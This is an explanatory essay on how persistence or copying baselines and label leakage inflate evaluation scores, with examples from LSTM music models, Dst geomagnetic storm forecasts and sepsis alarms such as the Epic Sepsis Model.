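Ycart and Benetos (2017), in *A Study on LSTM Networks for Polyphonic Music Sequence Modelling*, deliberately used a very simple model. An LSTM (long short-term memory) network is a neural network that carries information forward from step to step. Theirs had a single hidden layer and gave each of the 88 pitches a probability of sounding next, which a threshold then turned into yes or no. They trained it on two collections:

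- The synthetic set has more than 36,000 three-second files in C major, in which notes can change only on the beat, once a second.
- The piano set has 307 classical pieces, cut to their first minute. Copies transposed into other keys expanded it from 5 hours to 60.

The music was sampled either every 10 milliseconds or every sixteenth note. With 10-millisecond steps, every network trained on the expanded piano set reached an F-measure of 0.966 on the validation data. With sixteenth-note steps, the best network reached only 0.601 on the test data.

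### Why finer steps raise the score

Ycart and Benetos attribute the gap to held notes. With both 10-millisecond and sixteenth-note time steps, the network had learned to repeat the notes already sounding and was uncertain when notes changed. In the synthetic set, a beat lasts 100 steps of 10 milliseconds but only four sixteenth-note steps, so changes per step are 25 times as frequent with sixteenth-note steps.

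Copying makes two errors per note however long the note lasts, so its F-measure is 1 − 1/L if notes last L steps on average. For separate one-second notes, using shorter time steps raises the score from 0.75 at four steps per note to 0.99 at 100 and 0.999 at 1,000, although the model still only copies the previous step.

The 2017 paper had no copying baseline. Ycart added one in a doctoral thesis, *Music Language Models for Automatic Music Transcription* (2020), and tried more step lengths on the piano set.

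| Time step | Copying (F-measure) | LSTM (F-measure) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| 180 milliseconds | 61.6% | 61.4% |
| 48th note | 83.8% | 84.1% |
| 16th note | 60.8% | 63.3% |
| One step per new onset | 41.1% | 46.2% |

With 10-millisecond steps, the network and the copying baseline are tied. The baseline's score implies that notes last about 30 steps on average, or 0.3 seconds. The network's lead over copying is largest in the last row, where the network's score is lowest. The best sixteenth-note network of 2017 scored about the same as the thesis's copying baseline, so it may have been no better than copying by this measure.

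Sampling music at short intervals can also limit what a network learns. Korzeniowski and Widmer (2017), in *On the Futility of Learning Complex Frame-Level Language Models for Chord Recognition*, compared an LSTM with a Markov chain, which looks only at the current chord. Both models predicted the next chord label in pop songs, with 25 possible labels and ten predictions per second. The average log-probability of the correct label was nearly equal, at −0.266 for the LSTM and −0.273 for the chain. When the chord changed, the LSTM typically gave the correct new chord a probability of 0.54% and the chain 0.44%, compared with 4% for a random guess among the 25 labels.

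These averages imply that the chord changed in about 4.3% of frames. A model that can't tell when a change is coming has to divide a probability of about 4.3% among all the possible new chords. Dividing the probability it gave the correct new chord by 0.043 therefore gives its probability for that chord given that a change has occurred. This is about 10% for the chain and 13% for the network. Korzeniowski and Widmer then reduced each chord to a single symbol, however long it lasted, and retrained both models. The chain stayed at 10%, but the network rose to 20%. The network could learn which chords tend to follow each other, but it had learned much less of this when trained on frames.

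### What the lower-scoring model had learned

The sixteenth-note network of 2017 had learned some musical structure that its score didn't reflect. On the synthetic set, it gave a small probability to every note of the C major scale at each beat and ruled out the notes outside the scale. It did so even when a note was held across the beat and the correct prediction was to continue it. The 10-millisecond network did not show this pattern.

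On real piano music, the network with sixteenth-note steps shifted some probability to new notes at every eighth note, and more at every quarter note. The new notes were mostly in the key of the piece. This appeared only in networks trained on the transposed copies. To check whether longer steps alone could explain the rhythmic pattern, Ycart later used steps of 180 milliseconds, the average length of a sixteenth note. The pattern disappeared, so it depended on the steps lining up with the beat.

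None of this raises the F-measure. A 10% chance of a new note falls below the threshold and counts as silence. If the network lowers the probability of a held note enough to drop it, that counts as an error.

### Cleaning up transcriptions

Ycart and Benetos also tested whether their networks could correct the output of existing transcription software, using one short Chopin prelude. With 10-millisecond steps, the F-measure of the transcription rose from 0.455 to at most 0.460. The gain came from smoothing a few isolated frames. The network added no missing notes and removed very few false ones. Ycart and Benetos compare its effect to that of a median filter, which uses no musical information and replaces each value with the middle value of its neighbors.

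With sixteenth-note steps, the networks made the transcription worse, lowering its F-measure from 0.526 to between 0.434 and 0.481. This was partly because they reacted to the input one frame late, turning notes on one frame after they appeared and off one frame after they disappeared. When Ycart and Benetos shifted the output back by one frame, its scores were very close to those of the uncorrected transcription, sometimes identical and never better. The test was hard because the networks had trained on clean piano rolls rather than error-filled transcriptions, and a single piece is little evidence of how well the method could work. But the result of the shift is hard to explain unless the networks were mostly copying.

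A better score with sixteenth-note steps doesn't prove that a model has learned rhythm. In a later experiment, Ycart trained networks directly on the output of transcription software. Moving from 10-millisecond to sixteenth-note steps raised the F-measure for detected notes from 57.2% to 62.2%, but rounding the 10-millisecond network's output to a sixteenth-note grid raised it to 62.8%. The whole gain could therefore have come from tidier note lengths.

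### Scoring note changes separately

Ycart and Benetos (2020), in *Learning and Evaluation Methodologies for Polyphonic Music Sequence Prediction With LSTMs*, proposed scores that separate note changes from held notes. The formulas and results below are from Ycart's thesis, which covers the same work. The scores are based on cross-entropy. The loss for each pitch is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, and the sum over the 88 pitches is the loss H(t) at step t. Lower is better, and the calculation doesn't use a threshold.

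Let d(t) be the number of pitches that started or stopped at step t. The two main scores are

transition cross-entropy = average of H(t)/d(t) over steps where d(t) > 0,

steady-state cross-entropy = average of H(t) over steps where d(t) = 0.

Models that tend to repeat their input make one extra error for each pitch that changes, and dividing by d(t) corrects for this. A model needs to do well on both steady steps and transitions, because a model that copies is nearly perfect on steady steps, and one that is always unsure can score well on transitions.

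Copying gives probabilities of 0 and 1, so any error would make the loss infinite. To avoid this, Ycart replaced them with 0.001 and 0.999. Copying then has a loss of about 6.94 on transitions and 0.088 on steady steps. These losses don't depend on the step length, whereas the F-measure of copying improves as the steps get shorter.

The 0.001 is arbitrary, though, and it makes the copy easy to beat. A fairer baseline would be a tuned copy that gives every sounding note the same chance of stopping and every silent pitch the same chance of starting, each set to its average rate. At 10 milliseconds, the thesis's averages imply about a 3.3% chance of stopping and a 0.1% chance of starting. The last column below is a rough estimate of the tuned copy's score.

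| Time step | LSTM, transitions | LSTM, steady steps | Tuned copy, steady steps (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 4.58 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 180 milliseconds | 2.66 | 2.56 | 2.5 |
| 48th note | 3.05 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| 16th note | 2.46 | 1.83 | 2.5 |

On steady steps, the network does about as well as the tuned copy when steps have a fixed duration, and clearly better when they are tied to the beat. The second result suggests that the beat-based network had learned when a change was unlikely. This supports Ycart's reading of the charts, where only the beat-based networks showed a clear rhythmic pattern.

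The improvement in the transition score at 10 milliseconds, from 6.95 to 4.58, is weaker evidence than Ycart suggests that the network could sometimes anticipate changes. The tuned copy would already score about 5.2, so most of the improvement could come from assigning a higher probability to changes in general. Some of the rest may come from assigning a lower probability to very high and very low notes, which are rare.

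A third score, the pitch-profile cross-entropy, measures whether a model's wrong notes fit the piece. It is computed only over silent pitches, and it compares the model's probabilities with a list of the pitches that sound more than 5% of the time in that part of the piece. With time steps of 10 milliseconds, the network scores 1.26 and the copy 1.28. With steps of a sixteenth note, they score 0.86 and 1.23. A useless model that predicted the whole list at every step would do very well on this score, so it makes sense only alongside the other two.

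Ycart and Benetos also combined the scores into a training loss. In its simplest form, it is

S = √[(transition + steady-state) × (pitch-profile on transitions + pitch-profile on steady steps)].

Unlike ordinary cross-entropy, S gives all the transitions together the same weight as all the steady steps together. With 48th-note steps, training on S improved the transition score from 3.05 to 2.81 and the F-measure from 84.1% to 84.7%, while the steady-state score worsened from 0.52 to 0.98. With sixteenth-note steps, where changes are already common, the transition score worsened from 2.46 to 2.81 and the F-measure fell to 60.6%.

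The effect was most visible at 10 milliseconds. On Beethoven's *Für Elise*, the network trained on S gradually raised the probability of likely notes before a change. Just after a change, it ruled out other new notes, since two changes rarely come so close together. The network trained on ordinary cross-entropy did neither. *Für Elise* has short, regular notes, and the effect was weaker in pieces with longer ones.

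Among the models Ycart tested, cross-entropy had no relation to how much a model helped with transcription, although *Coupled Recurrent Models for Polyphonic Music Composition* (2018) argues that a low enough cross-entropy must in theory mean good samples. With sixteenth-note steps, the transcription software alone detected notes with an F-measure of 66.1%. Adding a network trained on cross-entropy lowered this to 62.6%, while adding the best network trained on the new loss lowered it only to 65.5%. With 40-millisecond steps, both networks helped, raising the F-measure from 56.8% to 61.2% and 61.6%, respectively.

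### Predicting notes instead of frames

Most current models of written music avoid the problem by predicting a list of notes. *Anticipatory Music Transformer* (Thickstun, Hall and colleagues, 2023) represents each note as a start time, a duration, and a pitch combined with an instrument. A note held for four seconds is one item in this list, but it fills 400 cells in a piano roll with 10-millisecond steps. The model predicts the duration when the note starts, so it can't improve its score afterwards by repeating that the note is still sounding.

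Thickstun and colleagues report separate perplexities for the three parts. Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would leave a model as uncertain as it is. For their best model, it is 1.49 for the start time, 3.29 for the duration and 2.12 for the pitch and instrument. The start time's perplexity is low for something with 10,000 possible values, probably partly because notes in a chord start together, so repeating the previous start time is often correct. Copying can therefore still be an easy way to predict start times in a list of notes, but reporting the parts separately keeps this from hiding errors in the other two.

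They also report the loss in bits per second of music, which prevents a model from looking better just because its data has more steps. In Ycart's figures, the LSTM's cross-entropy per step is far lower with 10-millisecond steps than with sixteenth-note steps (0.89 versus 5.4), but its cross-entropy per second is about three times as high (roughly 89 versus 30). Neither comparison is entirely fair, because a finer grid contains more timing detail to predict.

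Some recent models have returned to grids in a modified form. *BEAT* (Qian, Gu and colleagues, 2026) marks each cell as silence, onset or sustain, so a held note is distinct from one struck again. The model predicts one symbol for each active pitch in each beat, and each symbol covers four time steps. It can still repeat a "sustain" symbol from beat to beat, but it has to mark every new note explicitly. *Anchored Cyclic Generation* (2026) also groups several time steps into blocks. *Pianoroll-Event* (Qian, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compresses a grid into a short list of symbols, but it starts from a plain yes/no grid, which keeps the ambiguity between held and repeated notes.

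Both systems by Qian and colleagues are judged mainly on the music they generate, by listeners and by statistical similarity to real pieces. Copying does badly on these tests because each output becomes the next input, so a model that only copied would hold its opening chord forever. Too little repetition is also a fault. For *BEAT*, Qian and colleagues counted how many beats in a piece were new, meaning they had not appeared earlier in it. After 120 beats, the share of new beats in real piano music was 56% to 78%, depending on how strictly they defined a match. Their model came within about 1% of the real figures. One rival model repeated too much, with shares 7% to 11% below those of real music, while another repeated very little, with 88% to 99% of its beats new.

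## Forecasts of geomagnetic storms that arrive hours late

A geomagnetic storm is a large disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field. It begins when the solar wind, a stream of charged particles from the Sun, transfers energy to the region of space that the field controls. Severe storms can damage satellites, power grids and pipelines. The usual measure of a storm is the disturbance storm time index, or Dst. It is an hourly average, in nanoteslas (nT), of the disturbance in the horizontal magnetic field at four stations near the equator. A storm strengthens a ring of electric current around the Earth, which pushes Dst below zero (*Machine learning applications in the heliosphere*, 2026). Dst falls sharply during the storm's main phase and rises more gradually during the recovery phase. Researchers often classify a storm as intense if Dst reaches −100 nT or lower.

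Most hours are quiet, and each hour's Dst is close to the last, so the persistence baseline scores well. In *Verification of short lead time forecast models*, Wintoft and Wik (2016) pointed out that Dst forecasts have lead times of tens of minutes to hours, while the events they are meant to predict typically last longer. They warned that several metrics cannot be used to identify trivial cases such as persistence under these conditions.

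### A good score and a late storm

Laperre, Amaya and Lapenta (2020) ran into this problem with their own model in *Dynamic Time Warping as a New Evaluation for Dst Forecast*. They trained an LSTM, the same type of network as in the music experiments, on hourly records from 2001 to 2016. The model predicted Dst for each of the next six hours from the last six hours of Dst, the solar wind's speed and density, and the strength and north–south component of the wind's magnetic field. (A southward field lets in much more energy.) They trained it to minimize squared error and tested it on data from April, August and December, about 32,000 hours in all.

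| Hours ahead | Correlation, copying | Correlation, LSTM | RMS error, copying (nT) | RMS error, LSTM (nT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.974 | 0.980 | 4.75 | 3.73 |
| 2 | 0.934 | 0.953 | 6.85 | 5.69 |
| 3 | 0.895 | 0.924 | 9.00 | 7.16 |
| 4 | 0.860 | 0.899 | 9.91 | 8.17 |
| 5 | 0.829 | 0.878 | 10.94 | 8.93 |
| 6 | 0.799 | 0.859 | 11.86 | 9.57 |

The network beat copying at every horizon, and its scores were comparable to those of two recently published networks, although each group used different test data. Laperre and colleagues then plotted three storms from the test set. The one-hour forecasts followed the storms almost perfectly. In the three- and five-hour forecasts, the main phase arrived late by about the length of the horizon. The five-hour forecast showed the sudden onset of one storm five hours after it happened.

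Laperre and colleagues cite two earlier reports of a similar delay. Stepanova and Pérez noticed one by eye in 2000, and Wintoft and Wik found one in 2018 by shifting their forecasts in time and checking which shift gave the highest correlation. Other papers on Dst forecasting didn't mention a delay, and Laperre and colleagues could not tell whether those models had no delay or nobody had checked for one.

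### An offset in the copying baseline

Laperre and colleagues report a mean error (the average of forecast minus outcome) of 2.18 nT for the persistence baseline at one hour, which is hard to believe. When a rule copies a continuous record one hour ahead, each value between the first and last is added once as a forecast and subtracted once as an outcome, so only the first and last values affect the sum. A mean error of 2.18 nT over the whole test set would require Dst to fall by a net 1,500 nT or so in every test month, but Dst went below −200 nT in only about 100 hours between 2001 and 2016. Gaps in the data leave a few more values that don't cancel, but not nearly enough to explain the difference.

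The root-mean-square error reported for copying at one hour, 4.75 nT, also looks too high. It should equal the typical size of an hourly change in Dst, which the group's later results imply is about 4.1 nT. Removing the effect of a constant 2.18 nT offset from the reported figure leaves 4.2 nT, so a constant was probably added to the copied values by mistake during processing.

The offset doesn't affect the correlations, but it exaggerates the network's advantage at short horizons. At one hour, the network's mean squared error is 38% lower than the reported baseline's but only about 19% lower than a true copy's. At six hours the offset is small, and the reduction is 35% against both.

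### Measuring the delay

To put a number on what they had seen in the plots, Laperre and colleagues adapted dynamic time warping, a method from speech recognition for comparing sequences that run at different speeds. It works as follows:

1. Write the forecasts as m₁ … mₙ and the observations as o₁ … oₙ, and draw a grid with one cell for each pair (i, j).
2. Give each cell the cost |mᵢ − oⱼ|, the difference between the forecast for hour i and the observation at hour j.
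3. Starting from cell (1, 1), compute the lowest total cost of reaching each cell: D(i, j) = |mᵢ − oⱼ| + the smallest of D(i−1, j−1), D(i−1, j) and D(i, j−1).
4. Starting from the last cell (n, n), trace the cheapest route back to (1, 1). The cells on this route show which forecasts match which observations.

The route has to pair the first values with each other and the last values with each other. It can't skip a value or go back in time. Users often also limit how far apart i and j may be. Laperre and colleagues made this limit one-sided:

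0 ≤ i − j ≤ w.

The forecast for 3 p.m. can therefore match only the observation at 3 p.m. or an earlier one. Their "warping measure" is a histogram of the shift i − j, showing the share of steps in the route with each shift. It does not use the total cost.

For example, suppose Dst is 0, 0, −50, −80, −60 and −40 over six hours, and a one-hour copy forecasts 0, 0, 0, −50, −80 and −60. The hourly absolute errors add up to 120 nT. Warping pairs the forecast values −50, −80 and −60 with the same values observed one hour earlier, so these pairs have no error. The only remaining error is 20 nT, because the last forecast must also be paired with the last observation. The histogram therefore shows mostly one-hour shifts.

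The zeros at the start of the example can be paired in several ways with the same total distance, so the exact shares depend on how the algorithm breaks ties. This is a weakness for Dst, which is quiet most of the time. Laperre, Amaya and Lapenta noted in their conference poster, *Dynamic Time Warping as a new metric for Dst prediction*, that the shift is clear only in disturbed periods and undetectable in quiet ones. A histogram for storm hours alone would be easier to interpret.

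The table shows the main results for the full test set. The last column is an average calculated from the published histograms.

| Hours ahead | Copying, late by the full horizon | LSTM, late by the full horizon | LSTM, late by one hour less | LSTM, average delay (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 57.8% | 35.2% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 99.4% | 42.8% | 33.4% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 99.1% | 35.5% | 28.7% | 2.6 |
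| 4 | 98.8% | 30.9% | 24.9% | 3.3 |
| 5 | 98.4% | 28.0% | 22.5% | 3.9 |
| 6 | 98.1% | 39.7% | 21.5% | 4.3 |

For copying, nearly all steps have the expected shift, and the few exceptions come from the forced matches at the ends of the record. For the LSTM, the most common shift also equals the horizon in every row, which agrees with the plots. But at horizons of two hours or more, that shift accounts for less than half of the steps, so the network was not simply copying its input. The second most common shift is always one hour shorter than the horizon. Laperre and colleagues take this as a sign that the network could predict Dst about one hour ahead.

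The paper sets the limit w equal to the horizon, but in its histograms the LSTM's shifts run up to six hours in every row. At four hours ahead, 19% of the steps have a shift of five or six hours, which is later than a copy would be. A network given the latest Dst shouldn't be that late, so some of these matches are probably accidental. The rise at six hours may partly be an effect of the limit, because any match that would have fallen further back has to stop there. Since the measure can't register an early forecast, a model that was early as often as late would still look late on average.

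*The Dynamic Time Warping as a Means to Assess Solar Wind* (Samara, Laperre and colleagues, 2021) later used the method to score solar-wind forecasts. The score compares a forecast with an ideal and a non-ideal prediction, so it measures overall similarity rather than delay alone.

### Forecasting the change instead of the level

Laperre and colleagues blamed the delay on the high autocorrelation of Dst, and suggested removing it by forecasting the hourly change:

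ΔDst(t) = Dst(t) − Dst(t − 1).

The researchers repeated the experiment with the changes as the target and added past changes to the input. Copying then means forecasting zero change, as in the first VIEWS competition, so any variance a model explains is an improvement on copying.

| Hours ahead | Correlation | Variance explained | RMS error (nT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.630 | 39.7% | 3.22 |
| 2 | 0.393 | 15.4% | 3.81 |
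| 3 | 0.305 | 9.1% | 3.94 |
| 4 | 0.260 | 6.4% | 4.00 |
| 5 | 0.197 | 3.3% | 4.06 |
| 6 | 0.168 | 2.5% | 4.08 |

The delay largely disappeared. In forecasts two hours ahead, 48% of the steps had no shift and only 6% had a shift of two hours. The improvement was smaller at one hour ahead, where 45% of the steps were still an hour late and 43% were on time. At six hours ahead, only 1% were late by the full six hours, but those forecasts barely resembled the observations, and Laperre and colleagues caution that the measure means little in that case.

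The new network was probably the better forecaster at one hour, even though its correlation was 0.630 and the original network's was 0.980. The lower figure is for changes in Dst, while the higher one is for levels. Adding the new network's predicted change to the last known Dst gives a forecast of the level with exactly the same error, 3.22 nT, compared with 3.73 nT for the original network. Assuming that both tests used the same hours, forecasting the change reduced the mean squared error by another 26%, and the resulting forecast of the level would have a correlation of at least 0.985.

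At longer horizons, the results for changes and levels can't be compared in this way. The six-hour result is for the change between the fifth and sixth hours from now, while a grid operator would want to know the total change over all six. The mean squared error of copying the current value six hours ahead equals the mean square of that total change, so the original network's 35% lower error means that it explained about 35% of the change. The correlation of 0.168 for the sixth hour alone therefore doesn't show that Dst is unpredictable six hours ahead.

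The group's baseline for this experiment was also too easy to beat. It repeated the last hourly change, which gave an error of 5.16 nT one hour ahead. Forecasting no change would have given an error of about 4.1 nT.

### Does a delay prove failure?

Laperre and colleagues conclude that their network "effectively fails in its objective", although they accept that it learned something from the solar wind. It did fail to warn of when storms begin. But a delay doesn't prove that a better forecast was possible, because the best forecast of some series is a scaled-down copy of the last value.

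The network did more than shrink the last value. At six hours ahead, the best shrunken copy would have reduced the squared error of plain copying by about 10%, while the network reduced it by 35%. Shrinking also can't raise a correlation, so it can't explain the increase from 0.799 to 0.859. The extra skill may have come from storms already under way, because the current solar wind helps show whether a storm will deepen or fade.

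Onsets are harder to predict because the information arrives late. The spacecraft that measure the solar wind for these forecasts orbit near L1, a point between the Earth and the Sun. *Cosmic Ray Inter-Station Fluctuations as Precursors of Geomagnetic Storms* (Li, Ge and Wang, 2026) gives the warning time from there as 15 to 60 minutes. The experiment did not have this warning time because it used NASA's OMNI database, which shifts the measurements to the time when the wind reaches the Earth. Any warning had to come from the delay between the wind's arrival and the response of Dst.

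Wintoft and Wik (2018) concluded in *Evaluation of Kp and Dst Predictions* that the possible lead time is the travel time from L1 plus at most one hour. Without the travel time, the lead is at most an hour, which fits the second peak in the histograms. A five-hour forecast from these inputs should therefore show most sudden onsets about four or five hours late, however well the network is trained.

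Their study also shows that a model can be late without copying. Laperre and colleagues report that forecasts of the main phase were late even one hour ahead, although their networks used only solar-wind data and had no past Dst to repeat. Leaving Dst out of the input, another remedy the group suggests, therefore doesn't guarantee that forecasts will be on time. *Investigating potential benefits of future sub-L1 missions with STEREO-A* (2026) found a similar delay in modeled values of SYM-H, a one-minute version of Dst. With L1 data, the model placed the lowest point of storms about 48 minutes late on average.

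Past values of the index can still improve a score without helping to predict onsets. *Forecasting Geoffective Events from Solar Wind Data* (2024) tested a network with and without SYM-H among its inputs. The true skill statistic (another name for the Peirce score) was up to 91% with SYM-H, compared with 82% without it. The paper attributes the gain to the recovery phase, whose duration is easier to forecast than an onset, so the higher score does not necessarily mean better warnings.

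The best evidence that a delay comes from the model is another model that forecasts the same event on time. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Multivariate Functional Time Series Prediction for Major Geomagnetic Indices*, describe an example from the storm of May 10–11, 2024, when Dst fell to about −400 nT. In 24-hour forecasts, their LSTM missed most of the main phase and reached its lowest values only during the recovery, while two linear models that used solar-wind data captured the onset. This is only one storm, and the forecasts cover every hour from the first to the 24th, so the onset may have come early in the forecast window. Still, the comparison suggests that the LSTM failed to use available information.

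The remedy depends on the cause of the delay. If another model can predict storms on time from the same data, a different target or training method may help. If no model can, forecasters need earlier measurements. Laperre and colleagues favored a spacecraft at L5, a point well to the side of the line between the Earth and the Sun. The STEREO-A study examined spacecraft closer to the Sun than L1, which would measure the solar wind sooner but introduce new timing errors. With data from STEREO-A, the modeled low points came 2.4 hours late on average, mostly because of the method used to estimate when the wind would reach the Earth.

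### Later Dst models

Some later work tries to remove the delay directly. Li and colleagues report that recent machine-learning models, such as one by Zhou and colleagues with a "lag-aware" training loss, have reduced the delay, but that the travel time from L1 still limits these models.

Yu and colleagues' results also suggest that complex models can do worse than copying. They used data from 2020 to 2025 to test forecasts of the next six hours from a plain linear regression, their own linear method based on smoothed curves, an LSTM, and Chronos, a general-purpose pretrained forecasting model.

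| Model | RMS error, all hours (nT) | RMS error, storm hours (nT) | Peirce score for storms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain linear | 8.18 | 54.9 | 0.64 |
| Smoothed linear | 8.41 | 61.6 | 0.61 |
| Chronos | 10.10 | 78.8 | 0.54 |
| LSTM | 13.33 | 57.4 | 0.72 |

(Storm hours have a Dst of −100 nT or lower.)

The main comparison has no persistence baseline, but its error can be roughly estimated. The published errors and correlations imply that Dst had a standard deviation of about 20 nT in the test period. If its autocorrelation was the same as in the data of Laperre and colleagues, copying would have had an error of about 9.7 nT over the six hours. That is better than Chronos, which had no solar-wind data, and much better than the LSTM. The linear models would have clearly beaten copying. Yu and colleagues describe the predictable part of these indices as "dominated by persistence" and a roughly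 linear response to the solar wind.

The LSTM has the worst error overall but the best Peirce score for storms. Errors in storm hours are about four to eight times as large as the overall errors, so a model's average error over all hours is a poor measure of how it handles a storm. *Multi-Hour Ahead Dst Index Prediction Using Multi-Fidelity Boosted Neural Networks* (2022) partly avoids this problem by training and testing only on periods around 67 intense storms. Its six-hour error is 13.54 nT, lower than that of persistence on the same periods. This is higher than the 9.57 nT of Laperre and colleagues, but the two test sets are too different to show which model is better.

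Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmic-Ray-Constrained LSTM Model for Geomagnetic Storm Prediction*, tried to get earlier information from cosmic rays. These particles travel at nearly the speed of light, and an approaching solar eruption can reduce the number reaching Earth before the eruption arrives. Adding cosmic-ray data lowered the 48-hour error from 15.3 to 14.8 nT. At six hours, the model's overall error was 8.3 nT. It correctly classified 94% of quiet hours, 44% of intense-storm hours and none of the three hours at or below −200 nT.

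Ge and colleagues also scored whole storms, counting a storm as predicted if the forecast and observed intervals overlapped by at least 30%, and the model predicted 7 of 12 intense storms. Allowing for small timing errors is reasonable, but this rule is too lenient to detect copies. A forecast that copies its input six hours late would overlap a nine-hour storm by three hours, a third of the storm's length, and would count as a success even though it gave no warning.

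Li and colleagues then tested whether differences in cosmic-ray counts between stations could alone warn of storms. These differences were larger on average in the days before storms, but the rise was broad and gradual. A simple alarm based on them caught about 24% of storms, and more than 70% of its alarms were false. It did no better than random alarms covering the same share of the time.

Even a forecast that arrives on time can be hard to distinguish from a copy when the horizon is short. *Artificial Intelligence Could Have Predicted All Space Weather Events* (2025) reports that a model predicted both the onset and the recovery of the May 2024 storm one hour ahead. Its inputs included recent SYM-H values. One hour is a plausible lead time with L1 data, but copying the latest SYM-H value would also have followed the long recovery closely, so only the onset really tests the model.

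*Beyond Mean Solar Wind Conditions* (2026) studies the AE index, which tracks electric currents near the poles, and reports both correlation and skill against persistence. Its best model, which adds information about turbulence in the solar wind, had about the same skill at 60, 75 and 90 minutes ahead. A substantial part of the forecast still came from recent AE values, but the study scored persistence separately, so readers can see how much the model improved on it.

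## Sepsis alarms that follow the clinician

A hospital alarm can run late because the patient's record already contains traces of what the staff suspect, just as a storm forecast can run late because the model repeats recent values of the index it is meant to predict. The best-studied case is sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first symptoms are vague and doctors miss many cases.

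Hospitals use early-warning scores, which add up points for abnormal measurements, to spot such patients. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) uses vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate, and the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) grades how badly the organs are working. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* describes both as useful for judging severity but less effective at detecting the earliest phase of sepsis. Newer systems apply a trained model to the electronic record and recalculate each patient's risk every 15 or 20 minutes.

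### Suspicion in the record

A doctor who suspects sepsis may order a blood culture to look for bacteria, order a lactate test, or start antibiotics before the diagnosis is confirmed, and nurses may take measurements more often. All of this goes into the record. A model trained on such records can learn that patients with a recent blood culture often turn out to have sepsis, but the doctor who ordered the culture already suspected that. Such a model is a reactive solution that responds to the clinician's actions instead of the disease. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) discusses this problem as label leakage.

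Even a missing test can be informative, because it may mean that nobody thought the test was necessary. Some developers therefore include which measurements are missing as an input to their models.

The definition of sepsis adds to the problem. Sepsis-3, the current consensus definition, requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two SOFA points. Researchers usually infer the suspicion from orders for a culture and antibiotics, so the outcome a model predicts is partly a record of what clinicians did. If everyone missed a patient's sepsis, the patient counts as not having had it, and a correct alarm counts as false.

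### The area under the ROC curve

Most sepsis studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The ROC curve plots the share of patients with sepsis who are flagged (recall) against the share of patients without sepsis who are flagged (the false-alarm rate) at every alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more patients with sepsis but also flags more patients without it. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half.

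For example, suppose three patients with sepsis have scores of 9, 6 and 3, and four without it have scores of 7, 4, 2 and 1. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in 9 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A model that gives everyone the same score ties every pair and has an AUC of 0.5, so majority guessing is easy to detect. The height of each point on the ROC curve above the diagonal is the Peirce score at that threshold.

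The AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so a model can have a high AUC even if most of its alarms are false. It also doesn't reflect timing unless researchers restrict which scores they count.

*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) covers 40,132 intensive-care stays in Berlin, 4,134 of them with sepsis. The hospital's data lacked culture results, so the researchers inferred suspected infection from at least three days of antibiotics. Every patient with sepsis therefore had such a course, compared with 3.4% of the others. For a yes/no rule, the AUC is the average of recall and the share of patients without sepsis that the rule leaves unflagged. A rule that flags anyone who has had three days of antibiotics would score 0.98 over whole stays, although it could not raise an alarm until the third day of treatment. The study's neural network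 scored 0.67, but the researchers evaluated it only on the hours before onset.

Models can predict patient outcomes well from clinicians' decisions alone. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) used administrative data from 42.9 million admissions, which included charges from the first day but not full medical records. Their models predicted death in the hospital with an AUC of 0.89, close to published results from full records. A model can evidently reach such a score with little information about the patient's physiology, though this doesn't prove that models with full records make no use of it.

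### The first large test of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells the medical-record software that serves about half of US patients. Hundreds of hospitals adopted its Epic Sepsis Model, a logistic regression that scores each patient from 0 to 100. Its inputs include antibiotics. In 2021 Wong and colleagues published an external validation of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, using 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's medical center. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%.

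The model's AUC was 0.63. With an alarm threshold of 6, it flagged 18% of all hospitalizations but caught only 33% of those with sepsis, and 12% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply a Peirce score of about 0.16. Of the 843 patients with sepsis that the model caught, 660 were getting prompt treatment anyway, and only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. Hospitals would have had to check about 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment was late.

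*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports Epic's reply. Epic said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and had not tuned the model as a hospital would. It also argued that the model would likely have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The point about missed patients is fair. The low threshold and lack of tuning could explain the number of false alarms but not the AUC, which covers every threshold.

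The two sides also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise.

### Moving the cut-off

Kamran and colleagues then asked how much of the model's performance came from scores it issued after staff had recognized the illness. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at the same center from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. For each patient, they took the highest score before a cut-off time, and they repeated this with several cut-offs.

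| Scores counted | Question this answers | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | Did the patient have sepsis during the stay? | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | Will the patient meet the criteria, even if staff are already acting? | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first sepsis-related order | Will the patient get sepsis, when nobody has acted yet? | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

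The relevant orders were antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of them came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. In the last row, precision is about the same as the base rate, so an alarm barely changed the probability that the patient would get sepsis.

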